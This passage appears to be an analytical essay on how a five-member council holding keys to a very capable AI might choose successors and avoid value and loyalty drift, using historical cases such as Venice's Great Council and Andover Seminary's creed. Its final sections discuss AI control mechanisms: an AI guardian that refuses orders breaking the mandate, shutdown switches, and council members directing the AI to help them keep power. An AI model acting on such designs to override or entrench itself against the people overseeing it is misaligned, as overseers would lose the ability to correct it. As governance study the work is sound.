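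Letting members choose which child succeeds them can slow the loss considerably. Suppose the founder who wants 70 per cent to go to mental illness has three children and picks the one who would give it the most. If opinions in the population follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the children resemble one another only through her, the child she picks will want about 65 per cent on average, compared with 50 for a child picked by birth order. This assumes that she knows what her children really think, but a child who wants the seat has an incentive to agree with her until she dies.

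Under co-optation, the council could search among thousands of people for someone who already wants 70 per cent. A founder who mainly wants successors to share her values therefore has little reason to limit the search to her family.

### Family successors in Danish companies

Evidence from Danish companies suggests that families often don't choose successors on ability, even though free choice should also allow them to pass over an incompetent heir. In *Inside the Family Firm*, Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006) studied 5,334 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2002, mostly at private companies. In a third of them, the new chief executive was related to the old one by blood or marriage.

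Simply comparing companies that appoint relatives with those that hire outsiders could mislead, because families may be more likely to appoint a relative when they expect the business to do well, or when it's small and easy to run. Companies that chose relatives were smaller and more profitable beforehand, with yearly operating profit averaging 7.4 per cent of assets, against 6.1 per cent at the others. After the appointments, their profitability fell by about 1.4 percentage points compared with companies that hired outsiders, but the reasons for the choice could explain some of the difference.

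To get round this problem, Bennedsen and colleagues used the sex of the departing chief executive's first child, which is essentially a matter of chance. A relative took over in 39 per cent of successions when the first child was a boy and 29.4 per cent when it was a girl. Before the succession, the two groups of companies were similar in size and profitability, and their chief executives had similar numbers of children and divorces.

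Any later difference in profits between the two groups should therefore come from the extra family successions in the group with first-born boys. These made up only 9.6 per cent of that group. If profitability fell by 0.4 points more in the whole group, for example, the effect on the companies that chose differently would be about ten times as large, or roughly 4 points.

Using this method, Bennedsen and colleagues estimate that family succession reduced operating profit as a share of assets by at least 4 percentage points, a large loss given that the average was 6.5 per cent. They reached the same conclusion when they used the deaths of chief executives as the source of chance variation instead.

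The estimate applies to families that would have hired an outsider if their first child had been a girl. Families that would have chosen a relative anyway may do better, perhaps because they have a suitable one. The sex of a first child has no bearing on who can run a company, yet it changed the decision in roughly one case in ten. The custom of preferring a first-born son apparently influenced families even though they were legally free to ignore it.

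Family successors did the most damage in fast-growing industries and in those with highly skilled workers. Outsiders were more likely to have been to college and to have run a company before. Supervising a very capable AI is surely closer to running one of these companies than to running a small shop. The five-key council could work around one incompetent heir, since four members are enough to direct the AI. With two such heirs, it would need one of them to agree to an order they didn't understand.

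Profit is an imperfect measure of whether an heir is doing what the founder would have wanted. A daughter who keeps an unprofitable factory open may be doing what her father asked. The Danish evidence is therefore a stronger warning about heirs' competence than about value drift.

### Families who keep real keys

Some families have kept the keys to holy sites for centuries. The Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem stands on the traditional site of Jesus's tomb. One Muslim family, the Joudehs, keeps its key, and another, the Nuseibehs, opens and closes the door. The Joudehs date their role to Saladin's capture of the city in 1187, and the Nuseibehs trace theirs to the seventh century. In Mecca, the Shaibi family keeps the key of the Kaaba, the shrine towards which Muslims pray. According to Muslim tradition, Muhammad returned the key to the family's kinsman Uthman ibn Talha after taking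 the city in 630.

These cases do not prove that families pass on their values faithfully. The Jerusalem families are Muslim, and the six Christian communities that use the church have often quarrelled over it, sometimes violently. A Muslim doorkeeper has no stake in a dispute between Greek Orthodox and Catholic clergy, which may be why all six communities tolerate the arrangement. The Shaibis do share the pilgrims' faith, but shared values are only one possible explanation of their case.

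The duty itself probably matters more. A keeper opens and closes a door at agreed times. If he refused, everyone waiting outside would know within minutes, and the authorities could change the lock. He does not decide who leads the prayers or which community may use which chapel. In February 2018, church leaders, not the keepers, decided to close the Church of the Holy Sepulchre for about three days in protest at Israeli tax plans.

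Successive governments also had little to lose by leaving these families in place. Jerusalem has passed from the Ottomans to the British, Jordan and Israel since 1917, and no new ruler needed the doorkeepers' agreement to govern the city. A new ruler would have quickly removed a family whose key controlled the army.

The Kaaba's key usually passes to a senior man of the wider family, much as thrones did under seniority, the rule with the highest share of deposed monarchs. The difference in violence is easier to explain by what the heir gained than by how the family chose him. (There is also a bias in which cases people remember. Hardly anyone writes about hereditary doorkeepers whose families lost the job.)

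A council could give a family an equally narrow duty, such as storing a key and producing it whenever the other members issue a valid order. Outsiders could easily check whether the family had done so, but the family would add very little protection against a bad order. A full member of the five-key council has to decide whether to use the key, and the reasons may be secret or too technical for outsiders to judge. The doorkeepers' long record is therefore little reason to make full membership hereditary.

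### How Venice's Great Council became hereditary

Founders may get a hereditary council even if they forbid one, because members who control the succession rule can change it to favour their children. *International Trade and Institutional Change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) describes how this happened in medieval Venice.

Venice moved away from hereditary rule before returning to it. The office of doge, the city's ruler, had become hereditary in practice, and a growing class of merchants helped end this in 1032. In 1172, the merchants established the Great Council, a parliament that could restrain the doge. Long-distance trade was risky, but people with little capital could take part because an investor could fund a voyage and share the profit with the merchant who sailed. Some poor merchants became rich this way, and their families began to enter politics.

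Puga and Trefler collected the names of 8,178 members elected to the Great Council between 1261 and 1296. They found that the wealthiest families were losing seats to newcomers. From 1297 to 1323, a group of the richest merchants made membership hereditary, a change historians call the Serrata, or closure.

In Puga and Trefler's model, the richest merchants avoided a revolt by first admitting some of the newly rich families, who might otherwise have led the opposition. The enlarged group then had a common interest in excluding everyone else. By the early 1330s, it had also shut poorer families out of the most profitable trade. The families who had been powerful before 1297 gained most, and later intermarried to keep control of the trade carried by state-sponsored galley convoys.

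Historians disagree about the motives for the Serrata. An older view, which Puga and Trefler reject, holds that Venice's nobles governed selflessly for the whole city and that it was not a sharp break. The republic lasted until 1797, so the change was compatible with a very stable government. But stability mainly preserved the position of the families who held the seats, and Venice lost the openness that had let many of their ancestors rise.

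A five-member council could follow the same path much faster. Suppose it fills seats by unanimous vote and can amend its own rules. Each member would like a son or daughter to inherit the key, and each needs the others' consent. They could agree that every family keeps its seat. Even a member who thinks the others' children are mediocre may accept, because her own child would lose a place if she refused. If a member has no children, the others can offer to let her name a nephew or a friend.

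Council members may be able to pass seats to their children without amending the rules. If members routinely accept a departing colleague's nominee and prefer people like themselves, a member's child will often seem a natural candidate. The child knows the staff, has heard the council's business discussed at home for years, and may in fact be the best prepared. After a few such appointments, a family could come to see the seat as its property. That would be loyalty drift towards the family, even if every heir knew the mandate well.

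### By-elections among hereditary peers

The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Britain's Parliament, combined inheritance with election for more than 25 years. The House of Lords Act 1999 removed most members who had inherited their seats. It let 92 stay, of whom 90 won their places in elections and two held ceremonial offices. When one of the 90 died, his heir inherited the title but not the seat. Holders of hereditary titles who were not in the House could stand for the seat in a by-election.

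Normally, only the hereditary peers in the departed member's party group voted for a successor. For the 15 seats whose first holders had been elected as office-holders, the whole House voted (Electoral Reform Society, *Hereditary Peers and Hereditary Peer By-Elections*, 2021).

Some party groups had very few voters. In Labour's only contested by-election within its group, on 30 October 2003, 11 candidates competed for the votes of three people, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Position on January 2019 Hereditary Peer By-elections*. The society, which campaigns to change Britain's voting system, put the average electorate in contests within party groups at 32. When the Labour peer Lord Rea died, his successor took the seat unopposed, according to the society's *Briefing on Hereditary Peers and Hereditary Peer By-Elections*. Four by-elections had more candidates than voters.

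In a 2016 by-election for a Liberal Democrat hereditary peer, seven candidates stood and Viscount Thurso won all three votes. Thévoz's *Roll Up, Roll Up, it's the Latest Hereditary Peers' By-Election* lists the voters. One of them, the Earl of Oxford and Asquith, had himself entered the House of Lords through an earlier by-election, so someone chosen by this system had a third of the votes for the next member.

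Elections by the whole House offered more of a check, because voters could compare several candidates and reject an unsuitable heir. In November 2023, members cast 259 valid votes on 14 candidates, and Lord Camoys won in the final count with 133 votes to 52 and 51 for his two remaining rivals, according to the House of Lords' *Hereditary peers’ by-election, November 2023* (2023). But voters could choose only people with hereditary titles. Most of these titles pass only to men, and no woman ever won one of these by-elections.

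The party groups also preserved the division of seats made in 1999. Of the 75 seats in those groups, 42 belonged to Conservatives and two to Labour, regardless of how the country voted at later general elections. On the five-seat council, a similar rule would stop a bloc of three from taking over the other two seats, because only the smaller bloc could fill them. But when one member of a bloc of two died, the survivor would choose the replacement alone, and the other three could do nothing about a bad choice.

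The 1999 arrangement was meant to be temporary, but it lasted until 29 April 2026, when the *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* removed the exception that had let the 92 stay. New Law Journal's *NLJ this week* (2026) repeats a description, from the parliamentary debates, of by-elections with "twice as many candidates as voters". The by-elections survived such ridicule for more than twenty years. Abolition took an elected government with a large majority in the House of Commons, which can eventually pass most laws without the Lords' consent. A hereditary council over an AI would be as hard to abolish as its members wished, unless somebody outside it had a comparable power that the AI couldn't help the members resist.

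## Provisions meant to hold successors to the original purpose

A succession rule determines who joins a council but doesn't oblige new members to serve the mandate. Founders worried about this can add other provisions, such as an oath or a second body that must approve each appointment. Most of these provisions work better against one kind of drift than the other, and any of them can preserve the founders' mistakes along with the rest of the mandate.

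### A pledge on entry

The simplest provision requires each new member to promise publicly to serve the mandate. A member who later changes her mind may still feel bound by the promise, and it gives her colleagues grounds to remove her. But its main effect is probably on who joins, since people who reject the mandate may refuse to promise.

How well this works depends on how many qualified candidates accept the mandate. Suppose 80 out of 100 do, and a third of the others would sign anyway. About 87 will sign, and 92 per cent of them will mean it. If opinion changes so that only ten accept the mandate, and a third of the others still sign, 60 people will be excluded because they disagree and are too honest to sign, and only a quarter of the 40 who sign will mean it.

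A detailed pledge slows value drift more than a vague one, but it may keep out Ana, who wants the AI to do more work on mental illness. She could promise to protect human health, but not to concentrate on diseases of the body. The same pledge may let in Ben, who votes for whatever suits a drug company, because he reads the mandate just as the founders did and would sign anything.

### Andover's creed

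In 1805 Harvard appointed a liberal, Henry Ware, as its professor of divinity. Orthodox Calvinists responded by founding Andover Theological Seminary in Massachusetts, which opened in 1808 to train ministers who shared their beliefs. *Trustees of Andover Theological Seminary v. Visitors of the Theological Institution* (Rugg, 1925), a ruling by the state's chief justice, describes their precautions. Each professor had to declare his belief in a creed when he took office and again every five years, and he was to lose his post if he stopped believing it. The founders ordered that the creed should "forever remain entirely and identically the same".

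The seminary's trustees did not have to pass any religious test, and the founders did not trust them to enforce one. The founders therefore created a separate board of three Visitors, who chose their own successors and could remove a professor for unorthodox beliefs. The Visitors had to sign the same creed, reaffirm it every five years and hear the founders' statutes read aloud at every annual meeting. Shaw notes in *Murdock v. Trustees of Phillips Academy* that the state's highest court had upheld the Visitors' removal of an early professor.

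According to BiblicalTraining's *Andover Controversy*, Andover's professors joined other New England liberals after the Civil War in restating their faith to take account of biblical criticism and the idea of progress. They became known for "future probation", the idea that people who die without hearing of Christ may get a chance to accept him afterwards. In July 1886 four men brought charges against five of the professors before the Visitors. Dwight, who spoke for the defence, called the four men "self-constituted accusers" in *Professor Dwight's Argument*.

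The Visitors removed one of the five, the church historian Egbert Smyth, in 1887. Four years later the court set the removal aside on a point of procedure. According to Field's dissent in *Smyth v. Visitors of the Theological Institution in Phillips Academy in Andover*, the majority objected that the Visitors had not formally made the trustees a party to the case. The dispute ended in 1892 with Smyth still in his post.

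The text of the creed never changed, but from 1900 professors no longer had to sign it, according to The New Schaff-Herzog, a religious encyclopedia. By then classes had shrunk to six students or fewer, and the seminary struggled to fill teaching posts, partly because of the controversy and partly because of its isolated location. In 1908 the seminary moved next door to Harvard, whose liberalism had provoked its founding. The Visitors accepted the move by two votes to one.

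In 1922 the trustees agreed to combine the seminary with Harvard's divinity school in a new nondenominational school. This time the Visitors objected, and in 1925 the court sided with them. An official who had heard the evidence found that, apart from the creed, the plan came as close to the founders' purposes as conditions allowed. He also found that orthodox and Unitarian Congregationalists no longer disagreed about the fall of Adam, because neither group generally took the Genesis story as history. Rugg held that these findings didn't matter, since the founders had meant their doctrine never to change. The court released the seminary from its creed on 10 April 1931, according to Pierce (1946).

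The creed therefore stayed legally in force for 123 years, but professors were openly fighting over doctrine after 78 years and no longer had to sign the creed after 92. It may still have slowed the drift. Rugg records that in 1923–24 all four Andover professors in the combined school still belonged to orthodox churches, while Harvard's own professors there included two Unitarians and a former Catholic priest in dispute with his church. But the orthodox churches had also changed, so a professor could belong to one and no longer believe much of what the founders had written down.

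The Visitors had the legal power to enforce the creed and had signed it themselves, yet over the years they let professors sign it with reservations and skip other requirements. A council that relies on a pledge will probably have the same trouble, because the people who enforce the pledge are exposed to the same changes in opinion as the people who sign it.

### Consent by a second body

Harvard's appointment of Ware as a professor, which drove Calvinists to found Andover, needed the approval of both the Corporation and the Overseers. The Corporation, which governs the university under a charter of 1650, chooses its own members with the Overseers' consent. The Overseers also voted on professors, and they approved Ware by 33 votes to 23.

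A second body that approves new council members limits drift only if its own views don't change. Suppose this body would give 30 per cent of the AI's work to mental illness, and accepts the council's choice of newcomer only if that person's figure is within 20 percentage points of its own. Nobody above 50 per cent can join, however far the council has moved. But if the second body moves to 50 per cent, newcomers at 70 per cent can join.

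The Overseers' membership has changed several times:

| From | Who sat as Overseers, besides Harvard's own officers |
|---|---|
| 1642 | The colony's governor, deputy governor and magistrates, and the ministers of Cambridge and five nearby towns |
| 1780 | The governor, lieutenant governor, state council and senate, and the Congregational ministers of the same towns |
| 1810 | State officials, with 15 Congregational ministers and 15 laymen who won election to the board (the state soon repealed this, then restored it with the senators added) |
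| 1851 | State officials, and 30 people elected by the legislature |
| 1866 | People elected by Harvard's graduates, who gradually replaced the legislature's choices |

While politicians sat on the Board of Overseers or chose its members, the board sometimes used its veto for political reasons. In 1851 it punished Francis Bowen for an unpopular opinion, refusing to confirm him as professor of history after he wrote against the Hungarian revolution. In 1855 it refused to reappoint Edward Loring, a law lecturer who, as a federal commissioner, had sent Anthony Burns back into slavery. That decision arguably upheld a principle that the Corporation had neglected. In both cases the board gave outsiders real influence over the university.

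Open refusals seem to have been rare since graduates took over the elections. In 1869 the Overseers sent back the Corporation's choice of Charles Eliot as president, but then confirmed him by 16 votes to 8. The two boards now draw on much the same people. A committee of the alumni association proposes most candidates for Overseer, and several recent members of the Corporation had been Overseers first. In 2020 three candidates nominated by petition won seats after campaigning for Harvard to sell its investments in fossil fuels. The university then capped the number of Overseers elected by petition at six out of 30.

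The charter of 1650 committed Harvard to educating young people in "knowledge and godliness", but the university has long been secular. Requiring the consent of both boards did not prevent this, because both changed along with the society around them. It's unclear whether the requirement even slowed the change, since Yale stayed orthodox for longer although its founding trustees, all ministers, chose their successors without a second body's consent.

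Consent probably helps more against loyalty drift. If Ben's company wants an ally on the council, it has to win over the second body as well as the members. But the second body, like an outside appointer, could stop all new orders to the AI by keeping two seats empty. This danger is greatest when the second body is independent enough to be useful.

### Mixed appointers and staggered terms

Founders can also divide the seats between two appointing bodies, rather than giving both a say over every seat. Suppose a court fills two of the five seats, the remaining members fill the other three, and any order to the AI needs four votes. If the three self-chosen members become corrupt, they still need one of the court's appointees to direct the AI. If the court becomes corrupt, its two appointees can block orders but not give them. A company or party therefore has to corrupt both sources to command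 the AI, though corrupting either one is enough to block the council's orders.

Drawing members from two sources slows value drift only if the sources move in different directions. Suppose a council chooses 60% of its members and a court appoints the rest. If the self-chosen members' views rise by ten points over a decade and the court appointees' views fall by ten, the council's average rises by only two points. If both groups follow the same ten-point change in public opinion, the council's average also moves by ten.

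Staggered terms can slow value drift as well as a takeover. Each newcomer joins four colleagues who can explain past decisions and interpret the mandate where its wording has gaps. In the experiments with a moving light, this kind of overlap helped a believable norm outlast its founders. But overlap also passes on bad habits, and staggered terms delay reformers too.

Fixed departure dates also need somebody to enforce them. Andover's Visitors had to retire at seventy, and their colleagues were supposed to choose a successor during the year before. According to Rugg, one Visitor turned seventy on 29 December 1921 and stayed on for five months before the other two noticed. They elected his successor on 5 June 1922, ten days before the hearing on the Harvard plan. The court treated the deadline as guidance, and the Visitors' decision stood. On a key-holding council, a member who overstayed could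 keep directing the AI, so her key should stop working on the day her term ends. If the council hasn't elected her successor by then, it has to do without the key.

### A bar on working for the overseen company

A bar on later employment is meant to prevent only loyalty drift. It would stop members from going straight to work for the company they oversee, as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar did when he left Anthropic's trust.

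A waiting period makes a promised job worth less to a member, mainly because she can't be sure of getting it. By the end of a three-year wait, she has had no vote for three years, and the company gains little by keeping its promise except a reputation for keeping its word, which may impress her successors. The delay itself has a smaller effect. If she values money a year from now at 90 per cent of money today, waiting three years reduces the job's value by only about 27 per cent.

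The company can also reward her in ways the bar doesn't cover, for example by hiring her husband or funding her research institute. If a council commands an AI directly, it isn't clear which employers the bar should cover. Ben's drug company doesn't own the AI but profits from its research, and if the AI works for the whole economy, almost any employer could profit from some order the council gives. The safest version would pay members a generous pension for life and forbid all other work, but this would put off people in mid-career, including most of those who understand the technology.

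### A time limit on the council

Founders can also limit how long the council itself lasts. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless somebody reauthorises them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill adds that the period could be measured by the amount of computation done instead of calendar time, which might suit a council whose AI could transform the world in two years.

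A time limit restricts how long a council that has drifted can stay in power, but it doesn't slow either kind of drift, and it also removes good councils. As the deadline approaches, members who have grown used to power may direct the AI to help them keep it. The limit therefore works only if people outside the council decide whether to renew its authority, and if the founders have settled in advance who takes control of the AI if it isn't renewed.

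Temporary arrangements can end on schedule or become permanent. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Forethought reports that they began negotiating permanent agreements after five years, that these came into force four years later, and that the temporary start had helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Andover's founders made the union of their two groups experimental for seven years, after which the Visitors and trustees, who held office under the arrangement, could vote to make it permanent. They did, and under the founders' terms the union was then to continue "as the Sun and Moon forever".

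### Who may change the succession rule

A council that can amend its charter can repeal any of the provisions described so far, including its pledge, its employment bar and its own expiry date. Whoever can change the succession rule also controls every later appointment. Making these rules unamendable would prevent this, but nobody could then fix a rule that turned out to be flawed.

Suppose the five-seat council needs four votes to fill a seat but only three to amend its charter. When a member outside a bloc of three dies, the bloc can't elect an ally under the existing rule, but it can amend the charter so that three votes are enough and then elect him. The real threshold for filling a seat is therefore the lower of the two numbers. The founders also have to protect the amendment clause itself, or three members could first lower the number of votes needed for an amendment and then change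 the rule for filling seats.

A high threshold for amendments helps only until one bloc has enough votes to meet it. The charter could also delay every amendment by ten years. With staggered ten-year terms and no reappointments, none of the members who voted for a change would still be on the council when it took effect, so they would gain nothing personally by voting for longer terms. But a bloc that expects to choose its own successors can wait, and the delay would also hold up urgent repairs.

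Small changes can also add up. MacAskill's companion essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes leaders who can secure their power for only ten years, but use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. One more doubling, to 80, would bring the total to 150 years. A council could extend terms from ten years to 12 during an emergency, then use the extra time to win agreement for a bigger change, and each amendment might look reasonable to the people who approved it.

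Suppose a charter that nobody can amend gives one council seat to the nominee of a medical academy, and the academy closes. The seat then stays empty permanently, and one more vacancy would leave the council unable to direct the AI. Careful drafting would prevent this particular problem, but over a century or two another will arise that the founders did not foresee.

At Andover, people stopped enforcing such a rule, the seminary's creed. A court released the seminary from it 45 years after the charges against the five professors. The court acted under cy pres, a doctrine that allows a court to redirect a charity when its original terms have become impracticable. Rugg stressed that the charity's managers could not use this power themselves, however sensible their plan. A council with final command of a very capable AI may have no court above it. Its members could still quietly ignore a bad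 rule, but then they would be choosing for themselves which rules to keep.

A looser mandate would reduce the need for amendments. Rugg remarked that if the founders had simply set out to train ministers for orthodox Congregational churches, the seminary could have followed those churches as their beliefs developed. But that mandate would have allowed the change in belief that the founders wanted to prevent.

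The best compromise is probably to give an outside body the court's limited power. It could change the succession rule only when the council could no longer follow it, and would have to adopt the nearest workable substitute. In the example of the medical academy, it could pass the right to nominate to another academy but not to the president's office. The council's members would have no vote on the change. This protects against an ordinary power grab, but somebody still has to decide when a rule has become unworkable. The outside body also needs a succession rule of its own, and somebody else must be able to repair that rule if it fails. At some point the final say must rest with people whom no further rule controls, so founders can only choose those people and make it hard for them to profit from their position.

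### An AI that preserves the mandate

Andover's human guardians drifted along with everyone else, but an AI might do better. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI as capable as a human at every task would make it feasible to preserve an institution's values for millions of years. They do not claim that anyone will do this, or that it would generally be good. MacAskill builds on their work in *Persistent Path-Dependence*.

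The AI could have three jobs. It could remember what the founders wanted, after talking with them at length about what their words meant in many awkward cases. It could interpret the mandate when a new question arose. And it could enforce the mandate, by refusing orders that broke it or by supervising the other AIs that carried out orders.

Storing the AI is easy, since computers can correct small errors and people can keep copies in many places. But the AI also has to learn about a changing world, and its values might shift as it learns, which is a harder problem. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest restarting the original version whenever a difficult case comes up, and telling it only what it needs to know. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

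The proposal depends on at least these premises:

1. The AI is aligned, meaning that it really has the goal the founders tried to give it.
2. The founders' intentions are determinate, meaning that there is a right answer about what they would have wanted in each new case.
3. Later members of the council cannot alter the AI.

If all three hold, the mandate survives no matter who sits on the council.

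Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to align such an AI. They think this task is easier than the general problem, because an AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and an institution that already dominates the world could use slow, expensive checks. That's plausible, but restarting the original protects only against later changes. If training gave the AI a slightly wrong idea of the mandate, every restarted copy would share it.

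Adding copies doesn't solve this either. Suppose five copies vote on a question and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if training has led them all to make the same mistakes. The founders could test the AI on thousands of cases while they were alive, but the council would need it most for cases the founders hadn't imagined.

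The second premise is weaker, because on many new questions "what the founders intended" may have several answers or none. Madison and Hamilton disagreed bitterly in 1791 over whether the Constitution allowed a national bank, so asking them would not have settled the question. Andover's creed was a compromise between two groups of Calvinists who read their faith differently.

Finnveden and colleagues have a partial reply. The institution could restart many copies, give them the facts and arguments in different orders, and let them discuss the case. If the copies still disagreed, it could choose a safe option and avoid the question from then on. An institution that feared drift enough could even stop all philosophical inquiry. But avoiding a question has consequences too. If the copies can't agree on whether protecting health includes slowing ageing, the safe option may be to keep the AI working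 on diseases that hardly anyone still gets.

They also suggest a test for drift. A less-informed copy hears an accurate summary of a better-informed copy's reasoning. If the less-informed copy is confident that the other has broken a rule it never wanted broken, the institution treats this as drift. The test would work well against a copy that had come to favour a drug company, but badly for a moral discovery such as women's suffrage, which a copy of founders from 1800 might well reject.

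The third premise conflicts with the council's power to change its AI. If four members can retrain the AI that guards the mandate, it can't restrain any four who agree to depart from the mandate, and directing the working AI already takes four votes. If no number of members can retrain the guardian, it has the final say instead of the council. Nobody could then correct a mistake in its training, which brings back the problem of a rule that nobody can change.

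As a middle course, the council could have the power to switch the guardian off but not to retrain it, and the working AI could be built to stop whenever the guardian is off. This would let members stop everything and call for an outside repair if they found a serious fault, while members who merely disliked the mandate would lose the use of the AI if they switched the guardian off. A shutdown would be disruptive if hospitals and power grids depended on the AI, and a bad council could threaten one to get its way.

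An AI guardian might also make succession less important, because it doesn't grow old. Finnveden and colleagues cite evidence on both sides about how much difference that would make. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if people did not age. Both can be true if most dictators lose power before they die, but large ideological changes become possible when one dies in office.

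Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few sources of change that its founders endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection. A council that did this would use the AI mainly to protect procedures. The AI could cancel a member's key on the day their term ended, count votes, and reject an amendment that lacked the required majority. These tasks have fairly clear right answers. The AI could also point out that Ben's votes followed the company's business plan more closely than the medical evidence, and the other members could check that.

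The AI could advise on questions of substance without deciding them. Suppose ordinary orders need four votes, but an order that departs from the AI's reading of the mandate needs all five and a published explanation. Ana would have to persuade every colleague that the mandate covers depression, but the founders' failure to mention it would not automatically defeat her proposal. Ben could still veto it, and the unanimity rule would make his vote more valuable to the company.

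Even with such an adviser, the members would have to decide what to do when the founders' wishes were unclear or mistaken. They would also choose their successors, and would have to keep the AI out of that choice, since it could favour candidates who agreed with its reading of the mandate.
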